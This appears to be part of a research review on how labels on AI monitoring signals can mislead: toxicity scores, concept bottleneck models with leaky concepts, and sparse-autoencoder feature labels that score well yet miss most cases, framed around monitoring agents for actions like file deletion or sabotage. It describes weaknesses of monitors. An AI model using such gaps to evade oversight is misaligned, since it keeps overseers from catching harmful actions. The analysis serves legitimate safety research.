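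Classifiers with similar labels agree only partly. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective's and Detoxify's toxicity scores on a set of tweets. This is weak evidence that the label is accurate, because Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, and may have learned the same mistakes. Perspective's correlation with the highest of OpenAI's category scores was 0.72, which means each explains only about half of the variation in the other. Some of this gap reflects different definitions rather than errors, since OpenAI's service has no overall toxicity score.

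The match can be much worse when researchers give a signal a new label. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even at the best threshold, F1 was only 0.33, the score a classifier would get if it caught a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its alarms were correct. Jigsaw had not designed the score to measure political incivility.

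### Professional moderators and wrong explanations

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how 25 professional moderators from Snapchat used labels. Each moderator judged whether 2,400 posts broke the platform's rules, 800 in each of three settings.

In one setting, moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw a generic explanation that named and described the rule the post had supposedly broken, such as the rule against hate speech. In the third, they saw a structured explanation that marked the relevant words in the post, such as those identifying the target and those comparing the target to an animal.

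| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | −1.34 seconds |
| Change in accuracy | Not significant | Not significant |
| Moderators who used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Moderators who used it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Moderators who ignored it | 12% | 8% |

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Structured explanations made them about 7.4% faster, saving 22 minutes per thousand posts. Nine moderators became significantly faster, but three became slower. All three had started with the structured explanations, so they may have needed time to get used to the posts, which came from a public dataset and differed from their usual work.

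The researchers deliberately included mistakes. In each setting, 10% of the posts were harmless, and any explanation shown with them wrongly described a violation. For example, one post quoted an insult about women to reject it, but the explanation left out the words showing the writer's disapproval. Another 10% were hateful posts with wrong explanations. Neither kind of mistake had a significant effect on accuracy.

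The sample was large enough to make this result informative. The moderators made about 2,000 judgments of harmless posts in each setting, enough to detect a fall in accuracy of about three percentage points if the judgments were independent. Judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the smallest detectable fall was actually larger, but the sample was probably still large enough to detect an effect the size of those in many experiments with lay people.

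Professional experience may explain the difference. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong explanations persuaded crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful, but caution that crowdworkers often change their minds even without new information. The Snapchat moderators knew the rules well and had the whole post in front of them, so they could check an explanation in seconds. They also said they still needed to read posts for context.

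The generic explanations are the closest equivalent to a category label on a monitor, and they did not measurably mislead the moderators. But most moderators looked at them only when in doubt, so a false one had few chances to mislead them. Human annotators or the researchers wrote the explanations, and the experiment included no numerical scores, so it can't show whether moderators would misread a toxicity score of 0.8 or trust one that was wrong.

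Research on Perspective has rarely examined how moderators respond to its scores. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they used the service: 83 tested its accuracy, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. None of these categories covers moderators' responses. The evidence therefore shows that the names are inexact and that some developers and researchers misread the numbers, but not that the names mislead professional moderators.

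A manager's misreading of the score could still affect moderators' work. Google's documentation suggests that a site with few moderators might publish every comment scoring below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A manager who took 0.9 to mean "90% toxic" might assume this rule would hold back all the worst abuse. The site would then publish the veiled threat that scored 0.5 without giving a moderator the chance to override the score.

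## Classifiers built from named concepts: phishing emails, birds and railway hazards

A toxicity score is a single number that doesn't show a moderator what produced it. A concept bottleneck model, a type of classifier that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first scores the input on a short list of named concepts and then computes its classification from those scores alone. An operator can see the concept scores, change one that seems wrong, and check whether the classification changes too.

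### From an email to a verdict

Two equations describe the model:

*c* = *g*(*x*)

*y* = *f*(*c*)

Here *x* is the input, such as an email. The concept detector *g* turns it into a list of concept scores *c*, and the decision stage *f* computes the verdict *y* from those scores alone.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a model of this kind that classifies emails as fraudulent or legitimate. Its concept scores run from −1 (absent) to 1 (present). The decision stage multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and converts the total *t* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

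The example below uses four of the model's six concepts, with invented scores and weights. The email reads: "The attached invoice is due by 5 p.m. today. Please open it and confirm the amount."

| Concept | Score | Weight | Score × weight | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alert | −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Time pressure | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attachment interaction | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.48 | 1.20 |
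| Operational tone | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Total | | | −1.28 | 0.40 |
| Probability of fraud | | | 22% | 60% |

The model estimates a 22% chance of fraud and classifies the email as legitimate. The operator notices that the email does ask the recipient to open an attachment, and sets that score to 1. The probability of fraud rises to 60%, and the model reclassifies the email as fraudulent.

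This kind of correction is useful only if the score measures what its name describes, which depends partly on training. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three methods. In independent training, both parts learn from human annotations of the concepts, so neither can adapt to the other. In sequential training, the decision stage learns from the finished detector's scores. In joint training, the two parts learn together by minimizing

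λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the verdicts)

where λ sets how much accurate concepts count. When λ is zero, nothing ties the scores to their names. The model is then an ordinary black box with words attached to some of its numbers, much like McDermott's "UNDERSTAND" loop.

### Information hidden in a concept score

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that its name does not mention. Suppose that half of 100 emails are fraudulent, and that a detector gives them these scores for "time pressure":

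| | Emails | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and fraudulent | 40 | 0.95 |
| Urgent and legitimate | 10 | 0.75 |
| Not urgent and fraudulent | 10 | 0.45 |
| Not urgent and legitimate | 40 | 0.05 |

Someone who knew only whether each email was urgent could correctly classify 80 of the 100 as fraudulent or legitimate. The urgency detector puts every email on the right side of 0.5, so a test of its label would find it 100% accurate. But a decision stage that can tell the four scores apart will classify all 100 correctly, because the scores also differ between fraudulent and legitimate emails.

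The leak can be measured using mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. Knowing whether an email is urgent provides 0.28 bits of information about whether it is fraudulent, while the score provides 1 bit, so the leak is 0.72 bits.

An operator can then make a correct verdict wrong by entering accurate information. Suppose the operator is certain that one of the urgent, legitimate emails is urgent, and raises its urgency score from 0.75 to 1. The new score is closest to the score for urgent fraud, so a decision stage that goes by the nearest score will now call the email fraudulent.

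A score for one concept can also contain information about another. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a cancer model that scores a tumor's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far the cancer has spread). The two are correlated, so the grade score may also contain information about stage. A doctor who didn't know this could count the same evidence twice.

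One test for leakage replaces all the predicted concept scores with the true values. If the verdicts become less accurate, the decision stage must have been using extra information carried by the predicted scores. But Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can pass this test and still leak.

### Swapping concept detectors

Another test swaps parts between models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained five models separately on the same concepts, then paired each model's detector with the decision stages of the other four. The swapped pairs should work if every detector's score for "blue" measures whether something is blue, and fail if each model encodes information in its scores in a way that only its own decision stage can use.

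They first used computer-generated pictures of colored shapes, which the models had to sort into five classes using ten concepts. The table shows the results of joint training as they reduced λ.

| λ | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy with swapped detector | Concepts scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

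In the bottom row, the models are almost perfect at their task, but their concept scores are right about as often as a coin flip. With swapped detectors, they do no better than guessing among five classes. Someone who trusted the concept names because the verdicts were accurate would be misled.

Training one detector with several decision stages at once made it harder for the detector to develop a private code. With λ at 0.1, this raised accuracy after a swap from 26.1% to 48.6%.

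Models trained to recognize 200 bird species from 112 concepts, with λ at 1, did much better, averaging 70.7% accuracy with their own detectors and 70.2% after a swap. Individual scores could still be unreliable. For one picture of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five detectors' probabilities for gray legs were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model misclassified the bird.

The good result for birds may also be partly due to how the dataset records concepts. Bogani and colleagues point out that the dataset assigns concepts to whole species, so the annotations can list a striped breast for a bird photographed from behind. A detector could therefore learn to recognize the species and reproduce its list of traits. Five detectors that had all learned this shortcut would give similar outputs and pass the swap test.

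Bogani and colleagues' own bird model was a harder test, because its detectors were trained on 198 species and then used on two sparrows outside that set. The published precision and recall imply that the detector for a buff nape, which the dataset lists as a trait of Le Conte's sparrow, fired on 17 of 29 Le Conte's sparrows and 24 of 30 Savannah sparrows, so it was more likely to fire on the wrong species. The two papers used different kinds of detector, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

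### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is harmless and often necessary. Developers can rarely list every concept that matters for a task. If the decision stage can use only the listed concepts, the model will be inaccurate however well it detects them.

Espinosa Zarlenga cut the list of bird concepts from 112 to 22. A model that used only those 22 concepts identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model that also passed 500 unnamed numbers to its decision stage was right 73.3% of the time, and it predicted the named concepts about as accurately as the first model.

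Correcting the second model's concepts also improved its verdicts, because its training had penalized verdicts that were still wrong after all the named concepts were set to their true values. For each species, about 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted signals were also in the restricted model's top five, nearly the same overlap as between two restricted models (4.45). When the model was trained without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

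Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be harmful. Some leaky models hardly respond to corrections unless their training includes such a penalty, and corrections may fail when new inputs differ from the training data. Leaked information can also help a model exploit accidental patterns.

In the model with 500 unnamed numbers, the extra information is in those numbers, not in the named scores. The display is therefore incomplete, but a score labeled "striped breast" may still measure a striped breast. In the "time pressure" example, the extra information is inside the named score, which makes the label misleading. Parisini and colleagues are especially critical of models that represent each concept with a long list of numbers, which they found to leak heavily whatever the settings. Espinosa Zarlenga counts some of these models as successes because they are accurate and respond well to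 corrections.

The gain of 26 percentage points is a strong reason to use the more accurate model. But an operator using it would sometimes see two birds with identical concept scores classified differently, with nothing on the screen to explain why.

A longer list of concepts would reduce the need for leakage, but people can use only a limited number. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a 125-person study by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. The full list for birds is more than three times as long. This preference is not a measured limit on performance, but it suggests that a monitor with few enough concepts for people to read will often have too few to make good decisions.

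### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues also ran two experiments on how people use labels. In the first, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, a familiar task with concepts that are partly a matter of opinion. In the second, 342 people classified pictures as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows, an unfamiliar task with concepts that are easier to see.

The researchers randomly assigned most participants to one of four groups. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's verdict, and a third also saw six boxes with concept names, colored blue if the AI had detected the concept and gray if it hadn't. The fourth group could also click a box to reverse it and see whether the verdict changed. Each person judged ten items without feedback, and the AI was right about eight of them.

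| Accuracy | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and concepts | Verdict and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds, when the AI was right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

For emails, all three groups with AI did better than the group without it. For birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better. But in both experiments, neither concept group was significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw only the verdict. The concept groups also did only slightly better than the 80% they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

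The concepts helped most clearly with emails that the AI got wrong. People who saw only the AI's verdict classified 55% of these emails correctly, while people who also saw the concepts classified 68% correctly (*p* = 0.047). People who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better than the verdict-only group. The published averages for birds suggest no similar benefit from simply showing the concepts. People rejected roughly 55% of wrong verdicts without concepts and 50% with them, though rounding makes both figures uncertain by four or five points. Participants did not answer before seeing the AI's verdict, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated from these experiments.

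Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable concepts can help when a task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people actually use the controls. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding those people raises the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, compared with 79% for verdicts alone, a difference that is barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

This comparison removes inactive people from one group but not the other, so it may simply reflect more motivated participants. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement for emails. It still raised the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts, from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds with no AI for emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for birds. One would expect an improvement in both experiments if the people who clicked were more careful to begin with.

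### Wrong concepts on the screen

The phishing model classified 92.3% of test emails correctly, but some of its concept detectors were poor. Of 1,000 test emails, 67 encouraged the recipient to open an attachment, and the detector for that concept caught about five of them. An operator worried about malicious attachments would have learned almost nothing from a gray "attachment interaction" box. The concept was too rare for these misses to lower the model's overall accuracy much.

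The researchers also changed some of the names used in training to make them easier to understand on the screen. A detector trained to find a "brown crown" appeared as "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft or raised group of feathers. The new label described the shape of the feathers rather than their color.

Participants left most wrong concepts unchanged, reversing 22% of them in emails and 33% in pictures of birds, compared with 9% and 5% of correct ones. Participants who clicked at least once reversed about a third of the wrong email concepts and half of the wrong bird concepts. Some people may have noticed an error without fixing it, and others may have clicked just to see what would happen. The email figures are also less certain, because two of the researchers at first agreed on only 74% of the email concepts, compared with 90% for birds.

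When people changed at least one bird concept, they classified the picture correctly 88% of the time, compared with 79% when they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. People chose when to make changes, so the changes may not have caused the difference for birds.

Bogani and colleagues also explored whether seeing wrong concepts made people trust the model less. They looked at bird pictures for which the AI's verdict was right, and measured trust by whether people accepted that verdict. Each picture had at most two wrong concepts.

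Among people who could not edit the concepts, each wrong concept multiplied the odds of accepting the verdict by 0.72. One wrong concept would therefore lower a 90% chance of acceptance to about 87%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so the true effect could be a large loss of trust, no change or a gain. Among people who could edit the concepts, each wrong one multiplied the odds by 1.21, with an interval from 0.56 to 2.62.

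The two groups differed significantly (*p* = 0.042), but neither showed a significant effect on its own. This is weak evidence that editing changes how people respond to wrong concepts, and it does not establish that wrong concepts reduce trust. The trust questionnaire showed no overall difference between the groups with AI. However, people who had edited concepts were less likely to think the system could outperform a human novice than people who saw only verdicts.

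### Corrections by doctors and blackjack players

Furby and colleagues had found a year earlier that better concept scores do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Twelve doctors with dermatology expertise each examined ten images of skin growths, with help from a model that was right about 70% of them. They could use sliders to change the model's concept scores. Seven doctors made 93 changes, only 14 of which altered the model's verdict. The changes generally improved the accuracy of the concept scores, but not the overall accuracy of the model's verdicts. The doctors' own accuracy was almost the same with changes (78.6%) as without them (78.0%).

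In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model that recognized the cards and suggested moves. Of the 52 players who could change concept scores, 23 did so. Players agreed with the model on 87% of the moves for which they had changed a score and 77% of the others, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Seeing the concepts without being able to change them did improve accuracy compared with seeing only the suggested move (*p* = 0.042).

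Furby and colleagues suggest that people and models rely on different concepts, so a correction that seems important to a doctor may have little weight in the model. Leakage could produce the same result. The researchers also classified almost half of the doctors' changes as attempts to explore how the model worked or as signs of uncertainty, rather than as corrections.

They also see signs of overtrust. When doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right about only 70% of the images. But doctors may have left the concepts alone mainly when the model was right, in which case high agreement would be sensible. It is more worrying that agreement rose among blackjack players without a clear rise in accuracy, although each group had only 13 people.

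### Errors people penalized and forgave

People may tolerate some wrong concepts more than others. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people without railway expertise to evaluate an AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI was simulated, so Müller could control its errors. For each scene, participants saw the AI's verdict and five image snippets that supposedly showed what it had recognized. The snippets had no written labels. Participants then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

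The examples in the table are for a scene in which someone is walking on the tracks. The ratings are averages over all scenes.

| Type of concept | What the snippets showed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Over-general | People on tracks doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
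| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Participants strongly penalized concepts that got people's relation to the tracks wrong, and irrelevant concepts even more. They were fairly lenient about wrong actions. They rated over-general concepts about the same as ones that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected them to value the over-general concepts, which could indicate that the AI had learned that being on the tracks is dangerous whatever a person is doing there.

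The novices may have forgiven errors that an expert would consider serious. Forgiving a wrong action makes sense if it has no bearing on the danger, but Müller notes that train drivers pay attention to what people are doing and seem to intend.

The AI's verdict affected participants' ratings even more than its concept did. They gave the AI average ratings of 44 to 51 when they agreed with its verdict but its concept was irrelevant, compared with only 33 to 41 when its concept was precise but they disagreed with its verdict. An AI that reached the right answer by looking at clothes got a better rating than one that recognized the situation correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. People who judge a monitor this way could easily overlook a bad concept as long as the verdicts seem right.

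Participants also wrote their own labels for the snippets. When the snippets shared only a feature such as clothing, just 42% of the labels mentioned that kind of feature, and some said only "person" or "man". People could tell that a concept was poor without identifying the concept. This also matters for sparse autoencoder features, since people label those by looking at examples.

Müller measured ratings rather than decisions, so the experiment does not show how often people would follow a verdict based on a wrong concept.

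### More explanation and more confidence in wrong outputs

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), six radiologists assessed 36 lung nodules (small growths that can be cancerous) with help from an AI. For 12 nodules, they saw only the AI's estimate of how likely the nodule was to be malignant. For another 12, they also saw scores for named attributes, such as how round the nodule was and how sharp its edges were. For the last 12, they also saw example images of each attribute. The AI was wrong for half of the nodules in each set.

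The radiologists' confidence in the AI tended to rise with the amount of explanation when the AI was wrong, but stayed about the same when it was right. The fullest explanations made their diagnoses more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Attribute scores alone made little difference to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

These radiologists knew the attributes well and used them in their own diagnoses. Five of the six said the attribute scores helped them assess malignancy, and some appreciated being reminded what to look for. The familiar criteria may have made the AI's reasoning seem sound even when its conclusion was wrong.

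The evidence is weak, however. Each set contained only six wrong estimates, and Gallée and colleagues report no significance tests. The three sets also contained different nodules, so the nodules shown with the fullest explanations may have been harder to diagnose. The radiologists worked from a single flat image instead of the adjustable 3D scans they normally use, which may have made them more willing to defer to the AI.

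## How sparse-autoencoder features get their labels and why bad labels pass the tests

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) get their labels after training, unlike the concepts in a concept bottleneck model, which developers name beforehand. Usually one language model writes each label and a second one tests it. Research on this process tests labels and doesn't involve operators, but it helps explain how a false label could reach an operator's screen with a good score.

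### How an SAE finds features

For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model reads, an SAE takes one layer's activations, *x*, and computes two things:

*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

The encoder *E* and the offsets *a* determine how strongly each feature responds. The function *f* sets most of these responses to zero, so *z* is a long list of feature activations, only a few of which are nonzero. The decoder *D* holds one direction for each feature. Multiplying each direction by its feature's activation, summing the results, and adding the offsets *b* gives *x̂*, an approximation of *x*.

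In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalizes inaccurate approximations. The second penalizes the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. About 80 to 320 of these features were active at a time, depending on the setting.

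The formula does not reward a feature for matching a human concept. Researchers hope features will do so anyway, because giving each concept its own feature should be a compact way to describe the activations. Early SAEs did learn features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this hope on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four types of SAE they trained reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for about 71% of its variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. They mostly recovered common features. Real activations may behave differently, but the result is worrying for monitoring rare behavior such as sabotage, because the dictionary may have no feature for it.

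### How language models write and test labels

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran models on 10 million tokens of text and recorded which features activated. For each feature, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, to the language model Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a concise description. One feature activated on phrases such as "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Labeling a million features this way would cost about $200.

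A detection score measures how accurately a language model, acting as judge, can use a label to predict which texts in a mixed set activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts, drawn evenly from ten bands of activation strength, and 100 texts that did not activate the feature, so random guessing would be right half the time. In a variant called fuzzing, certain words in each text are marked, and the judge predicts whether those are the words that activate the feature.

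These scores agree moderately well with human judgment. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their texts, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with detection scores and 0.69 with fuzzing scores.

The choice of excerpts affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but predicted weaker activations poorly. Labels based on the full range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

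### A label that scores 95% and misses 96% of cases

Suppose a feature responds to "rm", a command that deletes files. The activations below are invented.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| "Run rm -rf build/ to clear the old folder" | 9.4 |
| "It ran rm on the backups and restarted" | 8.7 |
| "I used rm to get rid of the logs" | 8.1 |
| "Sunny 2 rm apartment near the station" | 1.3 |
| "The script calls os.remove on each file" | 0 |
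| "She dragged the report to the trash" | 0 |
| "Add two eggs and stir" | 0 |

A language model given only the three strongest examples labels the feature "deleting files". The label is a sensible summary of those texts, but they don't show that the feature ignores every other way of deleting a file.

Now suppose that 100 texts in a million activate the feature, which is realistic because Paulo and colleagues put activating texts at less than 0.01% of the total. Of these 100, 90 are about deleting files and ten are apartment listings. Another 2,000 texts, about 0.2% of those that don't activate the feature, describe deleting files in some other way.

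The detection test uses the 100 activating texts and 100 random texts. The judge picks out the 90 texts about deleting files and misses the ten listings. The random texts rarely mention deleting files, so the judge gets 99.8 of them right on average. The detection score is (90 + 99.8) / 200, or about 95%. If the test had used only the strongest activations, the score would have been 99.9%.

Yet the feature responds to only 90 of the 2,090 texts about deleting files, or 4.3%. An operator using this signal to find agents that delete files would miss almost all of them.

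More generally, let *h* be the share of activating texts that fit the label, *b* the share of non-activating texts that fit it, and *a* the share of all texts that activate the feature. Then

detection score = (*h* + 1 − *b*) / 2

signal's recall = *ah* / [*ah* + (1 − *a*)*b*]

A *b* of 0.002 barely affects the detection score, but it is 20 times as large as *a*, so it ruins the signal's recall.

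The terms "precision" and "recall" can hide this problem. In a 2024 post on the method, EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for labeling features, treats the label as a prediction of when the feature will respond. A label that is too broad therefore has high recall but low precision. An operator instead treats the feature as a detector of whatever the label names. With the same label, that detector has low recall because it misses many of the cases the label covers.

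### Harder tests for labels that are too broad

EleutherAI acknowledged in the same post that random texts are a weak test of precision. A better test uses texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. If the detection test for "deleting files" used 100 texts about other ways of deleting files instead of random ones, the judge would get all of them wrong and the score would fall from 95% to 45%.

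In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) developed a way to find such texts by searching for sentences similar to the activating ones. They report that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and that close counterexamples expose biases in existing methods. They also propose a method that revises an explanation repeatedly.

In a related study, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. They inserted particular tokens into texts and wrote counterexamples. The results of both methods cast doubt on whether the features track reasoning itself.

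Researchers can also ask a language model to write new texts that fit the label, then check whether they activate the feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) calls this property clarity. It reports a feature labeled "belt" that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Texts about belts did not activate it strongly.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two similar examples from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features and their labels. One label described instructions for web development, but texts written to fit it produced no activation. The feature responded to code in the Dart programming language. Another label described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these cases to promote its own labeling method, so they don't show how common such errors are. EleutherAI also found that sentences written from a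 significant fraction of 300 labels did not activate the corresponding features, though the model that wrote the sentences may have caused some of these failures.

This test comes closest to measuring the signal's recall, but its result depends on how varied the new texts are. If the language model always used "rm" when writing about deleting files, the bad label would pass.

A label can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Puri and colleagues compared a random sample of labeled features from Llama-3.1-8B with the 10% that scored highest on simulation, an older test in which a model uses the label to predict the activation at every token. The top features were only slightly better on clarity and were worse on purity, which measures whether a feature's strong activations are limited to what the label names.

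### Good scores from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features get poor labels when they come from an untrained network, which has learned nothing about language. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 100 features from each SAE and judged the labels by fuzzing.

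For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest model, but random networks still scored closer to trained ones than to a control in which Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared. The control scored close to chance, so the test could at least detect features with no consistent pattern.

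The likely explanation is that a random network still represents the same word consistently, so one of its features can respond to a particular word, and a label naming that word is then true. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to fewer distinct tokens than features from trained networks. In later layers of the trained models, but not of the random networks, features became less tied to single tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

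The experiment therefore shows that a label can score well even if the network has learned nothing, not that the labels of trained models are false. For example, a feature that responds to the word "lie" could have an accurate, high-scoring label in a network that cannot distinguish lies from truthful statements.

Korznikov and colleagues used real models but restricted what some SAEs could learn. For each SAE, GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features, using up to 15 of each feature's strongest examples. It then judged each label on 50 activating texts and 50 random ones. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 on average, while SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.87.

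This baseline was only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so training could turn it by up to about 37 degrees. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction of length 1 could still have a component of 0.6 in any useful direction at right angles to the starting one. Training could also change the encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature.

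Another baseline is more relevant to labels because its encoder was fixed at random values. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so learning does affect whether a feature responds to something people can describe, and the test can detect the difference. The result of 0.87 against 0.90 is better evidence that the score doesn't show whether an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

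### The same sentence in another script

A label may be accurate only for the kinds of text used to write it. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* using Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert text from one alphabet to the other without changing a word, so any difference in a feature's response must come from the script.

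Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma-3-27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The features carried some meaning across languages. Of the features active for either an English sentence or a reworded Russian translation of it, on average 39% were active for both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences.

Karne then took features that responded to both the English sentence and the reworded Russian one, kept those whose Neuronpedia labels described content, and counted how often they failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence.

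| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Karne suggests the model had seen less Cyrillic Serbian in training. This explanation fits the order of the results, but the experiment didn't test it.

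The comparison between the scripts is stronger evidence than the gap between English and Serbian. Karne chose features because they had responded in English and Russian, which makes those two languages look better. Karne therefore treats the size of the gap as an upper limit. The experiment also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that did not respond there might have responded earlier, so a monitor that checks every token might miss fewer cases.

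Karne checked a sample of the missed features by hand and found that most of the labels were accurate for the texts that activated the features most. The judge in a detection test might therefore approve these labels, even though a monitor built on them would work less well on an agent that writes in Serbian. Karne suggests drawing the examples from several languages, but has not tested whether this helps.

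### One label for 101 features

Different features can also get the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labeled by hand, using only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

Information theory gives a way to measure the uncertainty that a label leaves. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.50 bits, where each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. If a label covers *n* features, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ *n* bits to identify the right one. A randomly chosen feature has that label with probability *n*/722, so the average remaining uncertainty is the sum, over all labels, of

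(*n* / 722) × log₂ *n*

For "plural nouns", this is (101/722) × 6.66, or 0.93 bits. McCann lists the sizes of the 15 largest groups, and subtracting their contributions from the published total gives the contribution of the smaller shared groups.

| Labels | Features | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Plural nouns" | 101 | 0.93 |
| The next 14 most common labels | 225 | 1.29 |
| The other 91 shared labels | 267 | 0.63 |
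| The 129 labels used once | 129 | 0 |
| Total | 722 | 2.85 |

The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). This is an average, since a label used once identifies its feature exactly, while 101 features share the label "plural nouns".

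A shared label can be true of every feature that has it. For example, many layers of a model may represent plural nouns, and the same label would then fit a feature in each layer. Of the 106 shared labels, 60 covered features from more than one layer. The labelers also knew that some of their labels were incomplete. They had added notes to 70 features, and the notes for 39 of these used qualifications such as "mostly" or "except".

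The sample isn't typical of a whole dictionary either. Most of its common labels concern singular and plural grammar, so its features probably share labels more often than randomly selected features would. McCann expects features to share automatic labels even more often than human ones, but did not measure this.

Detection scoring cannot reveal a label collision because it scores each feature separately. The score depends only on the label and on which texts activate the feature, so two features with the same label that activate on the same texts get the same score.

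Features that respond to different texts can also share a label that scores well for both. Suppose the dictionary has a second feature labeled "deleting files", which responds to "os.remove" but not to "rm". The label fits the activating texts of both features, and random texts rarely mention deleting files, so the judge never has to distinguish texts that activate one feature from texts that activate the other.

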